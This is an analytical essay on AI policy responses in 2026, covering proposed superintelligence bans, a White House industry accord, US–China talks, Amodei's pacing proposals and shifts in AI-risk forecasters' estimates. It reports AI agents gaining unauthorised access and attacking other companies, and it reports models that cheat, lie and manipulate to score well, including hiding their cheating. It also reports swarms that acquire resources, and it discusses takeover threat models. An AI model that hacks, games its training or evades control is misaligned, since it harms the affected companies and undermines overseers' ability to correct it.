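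In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. According to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* (2026), the draft defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human mental performance in most fields, or that could plan to take power away from humans or overthrow the American government. It would ban anyone from developing, deploying, owning or financing such a system, or any AI that shows warning signs such as evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, improving itself recursively, or helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise frontier models throughout their life cycle. Individual violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could dissolve companies and seize their assets.

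Developers would also have to stop work on models trained with more than 10^25 operations until the new department had a system for reviewing them, whether or not anyone had solved alignment by then. That threshold is ten times the cap in MIRI's draft treaty and would not cover DeepSeek-V3. But the list of warning signs partly addresses the objection that a ban on finished superintelligence comes too late. After the summer of 2026, a prosecutor could argue that some existing models had already shown one of these signs.

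### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists four layers of control that they promised:

1. Controls inside the company to monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned.
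2. An internal team to check that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. A committee of independent board members to oversee the rest.

The companies also agreed to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The phrase plainly refers to the summer's break-ins. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding". The government appoints no common auditor and prescribes no testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose who examines it. The heads of Microsoft and AMD came to the White House that day but did not sign.

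*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). He had earlier told the companies that if they were building Frankenstein they should stop, which Miotti counted as support for a ban. The accord does not call on them to stop anything, though it allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

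The word "superintelligence" in the title is misleading. Trump dislikes the name "artificial intelligence", and the same day he ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence", or SI, where the law allows. In Washington the phrase now covers ordinary chatbots as well as what the pessimists fear, so an official American promise about super intelligence is no evidence that the government accepts their argument.

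### Talks with China

American and Chinese officials talked about AI in September while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical, but the White House uses "super intelligence" where Beijing uses "AI".

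The channel is a response to the kind of accident that happened over the summer. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting unauthorised access to computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree how serious an incident must be before they tell the other side. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.

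Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). The only guardrail that anyone has described concerns war. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that both leaders wanted humans always to take part in military decisions that AI makes (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This extends a 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new guardrail doesn't limit the building of more powerful AI, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appears in no written statement from the talks.

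Trump's other remarks that week were mixed on regulation. In his speech to the Asia-Pacific leaders he said, "we oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*). Afterwards he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, also quotes him repeating that "whoever wins SI wins", and Bessent saying that America must stay ahead. Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China.

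China's binding AI rules cover less than its officials say they worry about. The risks listed in a government committee's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 include models that deceive evaluators, escape test environments or improve themselves, but the framework is only guidance. The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* quotes the analyst Poe Zhao as saying that the binding rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the public. Regulators can inspect those companies' training data and algorithms, but no rule requires a laboratory to have an independent evaluator present while it trains a model.

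### The campaign to pace the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in mid-September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei made the best-known case for slowing AI development without stopping it. He asked companies to give evaluators the same access as employees, and democratic governments and industry to manage the speed of progress together. He also asked the United States to seek safety agreements with China while keeping its chip export limits. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably.

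He returned to the subject on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He then sets out five principles for an American law, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) describe:

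- Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model before training it or using it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine it for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, and the government could block both its release and its training.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A new model could not help to build its successors for 60 to 90 days.
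- Companies would have to meet set safety standards before pushing their models further.

MIRI would value the power to block training most, since it resembles a national version of the off switch. The waiting period is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If a company produced a new model every six months (an invented figure), a 90-day wait could lengthen the cycle to at most about nine months, so six years of progress would take nine. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models would continue the research during the wait. MIRI would find the extra time useful mainly for preparing a halt.

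Anthropic has taken some of these steps alone. It delayed the main training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, and will wait longer if Amodei isn't satisfied by then. It has suspended general releases of new frontier models, and it doesn't use a newly trained model for research on its successors for 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)).

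*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described the reception of Amodei's proposals outside his own company as chilly. Several critics suspected his motives. Hot Air, a conservative site, noted that Anthropic had just sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and argued that the outside evaluators he wants come from a safety movement that he and his associates fund. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, said that Amodei worries at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it, and that rules for the biggest companies let those companies write the rules and shut out everyone else. Dave Karpf, who favours regulation, had raised a related objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but did not want the leading company to set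 the pace for everyone.

A leading company benefits from a law that keeps its competitors from catching up, which is a reason to have someone else draft the law. It is a weak reason to think the rules would fail, and Anthropic gave up some of its own lead when it delayed training.

Others thought pacing was far too weak. "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," Casar replied to the second essay. Miotti argued in September that slowing down would do nothing to prevent extinction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to Amodei's "race to the top", the idea that a careful company can lead its rivals into better habits. He replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic must also race to build superintelligence to lead them, and that its best practices are still "woefully inadequate".

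So far Anthropic's rivals have copied its less demanding practices. In early December, Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #197* that OpenAI was now allowing at least some kind of embedded evaluator, though it had also released GPT-6.2 Astra. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic announced its delay only on 30 November, so it is too soon to expect anyone to match it, but Google's releases fit MIRI's expectation that a company that slows down alone mostly falls behind the others.

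### The measures against the five conditions

The halt the pessimists call for has to be international, binding, verified and enforced, and it has to stop training. The table compares the main measures as of early December 2026 with those conditions.

| Measure | Status | International | Binding | Verified | Enforced | Stops training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Signed | Yes | No | No | No | No |
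| Biden's executive order, 2023 | Revoked in 2025 | No | Yes | Companies reported on themselves | Partly | No |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Vetoed | No | Yes, in California | Outside auditors | Lawsuits | No |
| White House accord | Signed | No | No | Auditors each company chooses | No | No |
| US–China incident channel | Agreed | Two countries | No | No | No | No |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | Spoken only | Two countries | No | No | No | No |
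| Anthropic's delay | Until January or later | No | No | Partly, by embedded evaluators | No | One model, for at least six weeks |
| Amodei's five principles | Proposed | No | Yes, in the US | Testers and evaluators | Government could block a model | Only the models it blocks |
| Sobel's bill | Before Parliament | Britain would seek an agreement | Yes, in Britain | Abroad, depends on the agreement | Abroad, depends on the agreement | Superintelligence only |
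| Sanders–Casar bill | In committee | The US would seek agreements | Yes, in the US | A new department | Prison, closure of the company | Above 10^25 until reviews begin, then superintelligence and its warning signs |

The measures that include China are not binding, and those that would be binding apply only within national borders. The Sanders–Casar bill comes closest to the halt, but even if it passed, Chinese developers would be free to catch up.

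### Did the incidents move governments?

Soares argued in 2022 that a warning shot would probably not change much, and the summer of 2026 is the best test of that claim so far. Within about three months of the Hugging Face break-in, legislators in two countries had introduced bills to ban superintelligence, six companies had promised the president that their models would not hack anyone, and the two leading AI powers had agreed to tell each other about accidents. Soares, reasoning from the example of virus research, had expected a slower reaction.

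But the people who proposed the strongest measures did not have the power to pass them, and the White House and Beijing, which did, dealt with the hacking itself without addressing the race. Trump responded to a summer of rogue agents by asking companies for better controls while they went faster. This is close to what Soares feared, that a government would recognise the accident and ignore the trend behind it.

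It is also hard to separate the effect of the incidents from that of other events in the same few weeks. Miotti credits Coxon's resignation with getting lawmakers' attention, and Amodei's essay made slowing down respectable a few days later. Preparation may have helped too. The British bill was ControlAI's, and the nonprofit had spent months showing congressional offices a separate American draft, which would ban only superintelligence. That gives some support to Malo Bourgon's argument that policy work is useful when a plan is ready before an accident happens.

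The public's reaction is mixed evidence too. Conservatives were no more worried about extinction in September 2026 than in 2023, even though the agents had been in the news for weeks. Liberals were much more worried, but that could be as much because they disliked Trump's technology allies as because of the break-ins. The accidents were also mild, damaging computer systems but causing no reported deaths, so someone who expects governments to act only after a disaster can still say that these were too small to count as one.

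### The new Congress

On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Wiblin reports that they will have at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. The next day Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative who sponsors the House version of the superintelligence ban, called for the party to make a pause on advanced AI its priority on the first day of the new session. Later that month Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay saying it was hard to imagine humans staying in control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. Ansari then repeated her demand, adding that it "can't wait until 2027".

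The Sanders–Casar bill will have to wait for the new Congress, because it is still in committee and lapses when the old one ends on 3 January. It would then need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, including at least four Republicans if every Democrat agrees. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could get those votes, since Republican senators such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have pushed for action. Overriding Trump's veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects that to be very hard without weakening a bill until it is not much use.

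He is more hopeful about narrower measures that both parties like, such as making companies protect their models from Chinese theft, tightening export controls, protecting whistleblowers, and perhaps requiring companies to report incidents to Congress or install "kill switches". MIRI would count a kill switch as useful only if it let a government stop everyone. Companies could support most of these measures without slowing down.

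Voters have shown more interest in data centres. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that towns and counties held about 45 votes on them during the midterms and passed about 33 restrictive measures. People were mostly voting about electricity bills, noise and strain on local services. The AI industry's two biggest political spending networks put $50.7 million into the year's primary elections and then largely withdrew, with only 5% of their direct spending going to contested races in the general election. HR News attributes the retreat to the networks discovering how the public felt about data centres and AI itself. Opponents of data centres could give Congress some leverage over where companies build and what they pay, though a company that cannot build in one county can build in another county or country. A government that wanted to impose a halt would also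 need to know where the large data centres are.

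## Did the pessimists' estimates fall?

The pessimists' stated estimates give little evidence that politics made them less worried. Some said the events of 2026 gave them hope but did not put a number on it, and most of those who gave numbers repeated or raised their earlier ones. The estimates are also hard to compare, because people seldom give a second one for the same event and deadline as the first.

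### Two figures that look like a fall

Yudkowsky's 99.5% comes from the *New York Times* profile *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (September 2025). Thirteen months later, Soares told Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, that he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 50%, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026). The two figures come from different people, so they don't by themselves show that MIRI's leaders nearly halved their estimate in about a year.

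But the figures come from different people and describe different things. Yudkowsky meant the death of one man, with no deadline except that man's lifespan, while Soares meant the death of everyone alive within the next ten years. Yudkowsky also gave his figure the first time he met the reporter, so it is older than the profile, though it is unclear by how much. And "above 50%" is only a lower limit, so someone who believes 90% could truthfully say it.

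Suppose the reporter has forty years left to live and the risk from AI is the same in each of them. A 99.5% chance of dying from AI over the forty years then means a 73% chance in the first ten, because the chance of surviving that long is 0.005^(10/40), or about 0.27. Similarly, a 50% risk per decade comes to 94% over forty years (1 − 0.5^4). The same person could therefore give a lower figure for ten years and a higher one for forty without having changed their estimate.

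### The dated figures

In 2021, Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo reviewed a report on power-seeking AI by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Reviewers estimated the chance that such AI would cause an existential catastrophe, the loss of most of humanity's potential future, by 2070. Soares put it above 77% and Kokotajlo at 65%. Carlsmith's own estimate was about 5%, which he raised to over 10% the next year. Kokotajlo gave the *New York Times* a figure of 70% in June 2024. He had recently left OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly.

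In December 2024 a BBC radio interviewer asked Geoffrey Hinton whether he still saw a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. He replied, "Not really, 10% to 20%," and said "If anything" when someone remarked that his estimate was going up.

Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, put his estimate above 90% in 2025. *The Comet is Visible and Almost Nobody is Looking Up* (gcoleman86, 2026) quotes his definition, "the probability that future superintelligence will escape human control". In July 2026 Shapira (2026) listed Tegmark at 90%, without a definition, in a summary of past debates on Shapira's podcast.

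For comparison, the table also includes three people whose earlier estimates were below one half. It leaves out people with only one usable figure, and Mowshowitz, whose 2026 comments were about hope rather than a percentage.

| Person | Earlier figure | Later figure | Difference, and any reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | April 2022: chance of survival about 0% | By September 2025: 99.5% that AI kills the reporter | One death instead of everyone's, no clear date for the later figure |
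| Soares | Late 2021: over 77% for an existential catastrophe by 2070 | October 2026: over 50% for extinction within ten years | Much shorter deadline |
| Kokotajlo | Late 2021: 65% for an existential catastrophe by 2070 | June 2024: 70% that AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity | Wider event, no deadline |
| Hinton | Before December 2024: 10% that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years | December 2024: 10–20% within 30 years | Longer deadline. He said people had never dealt with things more intelligent than themselves |
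| Tegmark | 2025: over 90% that superintelligence escapes human control | Listed in July 2026: 90% | No definition for the later figure |
| Paul Christiano | April 2023: 22% for an AI takeover | November 2026: about 50% for a takeover if people build AI as fast as they can | The later figure assumes no caution. He cited cheating models, the Hugging Face break-in and the automation of AI research |
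| Scott Alexander | March 2023: about 33% that AI kills everyone | Autumn 2026: 25% for catastrophe overall | A fall, on a looser definition |
| Dario Amodei | October 2023: 10–25% that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | September 2025: 25% that things go "really, really badly" | Top of the earlier range |

Alexander's estimate is the only one that clearly fell, and he was never a pessimist in the sense used here. Politics is unlikely to explain the drop, because he doubts that governments will agree on a pause, and much of his hope rests on careful companies staying ahead and using their lead well.

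Soares's estimate of the risk may have risen, though his figures don't make this obvious. If the risk in his 2021 estimate were spread evenly over the 49 years to 2070, it would be about 26% per decade, and his lower limit for the next decade is now almost twice that. But he may never have thought the risk was spread evenly, and both figures are lower limits, so the rise is uncertain.

### Those who became more worried

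Christiano is the most informative case because he had long been the moderate in arguments with Yudkowsky. He was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026 and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In three public lectures in November 2026, he put the odds of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers take the fastest and easiest route (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He hopes for more care than that, but still considers the danger exceptionally high if governments respond only as well as one can realistically expect.

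His 22% in 2023 already allowed for whatever caution he expected from companies and governments, while his later estimate of a coin flip assumes none. Comparing the two figures therefore overstates how much his mind changed. But he calls the risk exceptionally high even with a realistic response, which suggests he did become more worried.

He gave technical reasons for his alarm. AI has begun to automate mathematics, and he expects it to do the same for AI research within a year or two, which could soon lead to billions of AI agents better than the best humans at almost everything. Current training produces models that increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get high scores. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks the Hugging Face break-in went almost the way an attempted takeover would, although the agents didn't treat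 humans as obstacles and weren't trying to take over completely. He thinks a swarm of AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027.

The same break-in had also alarmed legislators and the public, and it gave people close to the industry both fear and hope. The author Eli Pariser attended the October 2026 meeting of The Curve, a yearly conference in Berkeley for AI researchers, executives, campaigners and politicians, and described it in *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026). He reports that the leader of one AI company said the incident had substantially increased his concern that the companies would lose control. An employee of another compared the moment to December 2019, when something strange was happening somewhere else and few people knew what to make of it. The conference's host, introducing Pariser's account, says he came away sobered by the work still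 to do but heartened by how many people were ready to act.

Shorter timelines are a separate reason for worry. A November report by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, led several forecasters to expect powerful AI sooner, including Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz put the chance that AI able to fully automate AI research would arrive in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He thought it realistic, though unlikely, that humanity would pass the point of no return that year. In the simple model, an earlier deadline lowers the chance of preventing superintelligence, because governments have less time to agree on anything. So a forecaster could see politics improve all year and still end it with a higher estimate of catastrophe.

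### Those who took hope from politics

Mowshowitz also gave the clearest example of a political event as a reason to worry less. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down, though they did not yet ask for a slowdown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz wrote that the letter "noticeably increases my hope that we will manage to not die". He expected it to have an effect, and he took the number of signatures as evidence that support for survival was stronger than people had thought. But he also read the letter as proof that many employees were terrified of how fast things would go.

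He described the same mixture in *The Curve Bends You*, written after The Curve in October. A year earlier, he said, the odds had been against humanity, the government had been determined to stop any attempt to survive, and the companies had been determined to race. Now everyone was in good spirits and also terrified. "Hence the hope," he wrote. He credited the Hugging Face incident, Jacob Coxon's resignation and the events around them with waking up the public and Washington. He was still critical of the companies' technical plan, which he thinks is to have AI work out how to align its successors. He calls that close to the worst possible plan.

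In his Thanksgiving newsletter in November, Mowshowitz thanked the people who were "increasingly rallying to fight the good fight" and said he was thankful that "we are not dead yet, nor do we yet seem doomed". About a week later he wrote that, other than not building superintelligence, every plan he knew of for living with it involved handing power to AI or something at least as bad. His hope therefore depends on preventing or at least delaying superintelligence, and the letter and the public's alarm could help with both. He gave no percentage, so we can tell which way the political news moved him but not whether it outweighed the shorter timelines.

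Another writer, still fearful enough to title his LessWrong post *Today might be my last birthday*, changed his mind about governments. He had paid them little attention because he thought they could not be sane enough to intervene in the race to superintelligence. "I no longer believe that," he wrote. He said it was now possible to get some officials to listen to scientists, and he credited the 2023 extinction statement, the endorsements of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and Hinton's Nobel Prize.

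On the day Coxon's warning spread in September 2026, Yudkowsky wrote "Happy Coxon Day to all who will one day celebrate it". A Los Angeles Times columnist took this to mean that it was not too late to change course (*Will 'Coxon Day' save us from AI destruction?*, 2026). People would have to survive to celebrate the day, but Yudkowsky's joke gives no estimate of how likely that is.

Eight days later Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien marked the first anniversary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They opened *One Year Closer* by celebrating "still being alive and fighting" and offering a thousand free electronic copies, because "we need all hands on deck". On the political side they mentioned that Representative Brad Sherman had held the book up in Congress in January. Most of their review of the year concerned the machines:

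- In 2025 AI agents learned to do programming tasks that take a person hours.
- By March 2026 Anthropic had a model that could hack as well as a state can.
- In May agents began to break loose inside OpenAI, and in July some attacked other companies.
- Only at the end of July did OpenAI come "kinda-sorta clean", and in August the public learned that the truth was much worse than the first announcements had implied.

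They described swarms of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks, acquired resources and investigated their own mortality. Their title presents the year as a step towards the outcome the book warns about, although it also brought the strongest public reaction so far. Their call for help makes sense only if they think people can still change that outcome, and a month later Soares told Thompson that he did not think catastrophe was inevitable. He wanted governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI so that researchers could work on specialised systems instead, such as those for cancer research and safer self-driving cars.

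### The same number with a new plan

Kokotajlo's group became known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research and either kills everyone or leaves a few people in charge. In July 2026 the group published Plan A, which describes year by year until 2040 how to avoid that. Its core is a joint system with China for regulating AI. In the plan, the American government makes only good choices, while all other countries act as they naturally would, including trying to thwart the United States when they have a reason to. Alexander, who wrote small parts of the plan, calls it a wish list and "a road map" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), and says it is not another prediction.

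A person can publish a plan like this and still put the chance of catastrophe at 70%. The plan shows that Kokotajlo thinks cooperation with China could work if governments tried it, but not that he expects them to try. Its story depends on a government with unusual foresight, and even that government acts only after several alarming incidents.

Tegmark's case is simpler. His 90% figure is the chance of losing control once superintelligence exists. In the simple model, this is a conditional estimate, which political news doesn't change. His institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and he could still truthfully say 90% if it got one.

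MIRI made the largest change of plan, from research to policy, and its public figures never came down.

### Can political events prove the pessimists wrong?

In November 2025 three founders of Mechanize, a company that wants AI to automate human work, accused Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that nothing could refute (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu 2025, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*). One of the three, Matthew Barnett, is the former Epoch researcher who thought the response of 2023 showed that society was paying attention, not the Barnett who works on governance at MIRI. They argued that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or that such capable systems would be easy to make friendly, and then said that their theory had always been compatible with the evidence. They compared this method to theology. The three founders have a stake in the question, since critics tell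 them that their own work will destroy the world.

Most of the dispute is about how AI systems behave. A LessWrong user, S.K., answered the essay point by point and argued that no present AI could survive without people or take over, so it shows little that none has plotted against humanity. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum added that some dangers may not appear until systems are very capable, so arguments about them must rest partly on logic. Both may be right, but they also concede that today's evidence can do little to settle the matter.

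Yudkowsky and Soares have also made claims about governments and the public, which events can contradict before anyone builds a superintelligence.

When the pessimists say that the bills, accords and hotlines of 2026 fall short, they are applying standards they published before any of those existed. Yudkowsky set out his full policy in a 2023 TIME essay, and MIRI's 90% estimate assumes that governments don't respond aggressively. These standards haven't become stricter since, and the 2025 draft treaty is in some ways milder than the TIME essay.

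Some of their political predictions also proved wrong, and both Yudkowsky and MIRI admitted that the public's reaction in 2023 had surprised them. Other predictions are harder to judge. In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote, in a passage quoted by Kraus, that humanity was not going to solve alignment "or even try very hard". Since then companies have hired far more safety researchers, and Anthropic has delayed a model partly to improve its alignment, but Yudkowsky had not said what would count as trying very hard.

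The charge is fair for the smaller events, because the pessimists did not say in advance how much a bill in Congress or a jump in public concern should move their estimates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pessimist in 2025 had a conditional estimate of 0.95 and put the chance of prevention at 0.02. Suppose the pessimist had also published a 60% chance that a bill to ban superintelligence would reach Congress by the end of 2026 if superintelligence will eventually be prevented, and a 15% chance if it won't. When the bill came, the chance of prevention would have risen to 0.075 and the total estimate would have fallen from 0.93 to 0.88. If no bill had come, the total would have risen to 0.94. Readers could then have checked whether the pessimist's estimate moved as promised. Without such numbers, they can't tell whether a pessimist is being consistent or stubborn.

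Matthew Barnett's 2023 forecast of American rules against deceptive AI is a better model because it came with a probability and a deadline, so readers will be able to check it in 2035. One participant in the discussion of the Mechanize essay offered to bet up to $10,000 against short AI timelines or their supposed implications. Pessimists couldn't collect on a bet that everyone will die, but they could bet on something that would be settled while both bettors are alive, such as whether the United States and China will sign a binding treaty by 2030.

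The Mechanize founders face a similar test. They argue that AI will pass through a long middle stage in which it can resist control in some circumstances but is too weak to take over, much as Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't conquer the world. During that stage, people would notice problems and correct them. The summer of 2026 looks like an early part of that stage. Agents broke into other companies, and people made some corrections. OpenAI paused some training, Anthropic delayed a model, and six companies signed an accord. The founders had not said how fast or thorough the corrections would have to be, so they too could count almost any reaction as a success.

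### Why campaigners seldom sound hopeless or reassured

Many of these people are trying to persuade others, which affects how they describe their hopes. A campaigner who sounded reassured would give supporters a reason to stop donating and marching. In a July 2026 episode that asked for donations, Liron Shapira said that most people who worry about extinction then go about their lives without thinking of it, and that he would almost want to "fearmonger a little bit" to convey how near the danger is.

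Sounding hopeless can also do harm, because people who think nothing can help have no reason to call their representatives. *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (Shapira, 2026) links to a 2025 post by Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a writer on AI safety, whose title calls the claim that everything is totally hopeless "almost as bad of a meme to be spreading".

Both pressures encourage campaigners to say that the danger is extreme but people can still stop it. Soares said almost exactly this in October, when he put the chance of extinction above 50% and said it was not inevitable. He may well believe both claims, since they are consistent, but a campaigner who privately thought the odds were much better or much worse would have reason to say the same.

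It is harder to tailor financial decisions to an audience than stated estimates. Soares told Thompson that he doesn't save for retirement. He said he had paid nothing into his old Google pension account for a decade, although the headline in International Business Times UK makes the decision sound new. That decade includes the years before ChatGPT, the surprise of 2023 and the incidents of 2026. This is weak evidence, because someone whose estimate had fallen from 95% to 60% might still not save, but it gives no sign that the political news of those years made him expect to grow old.
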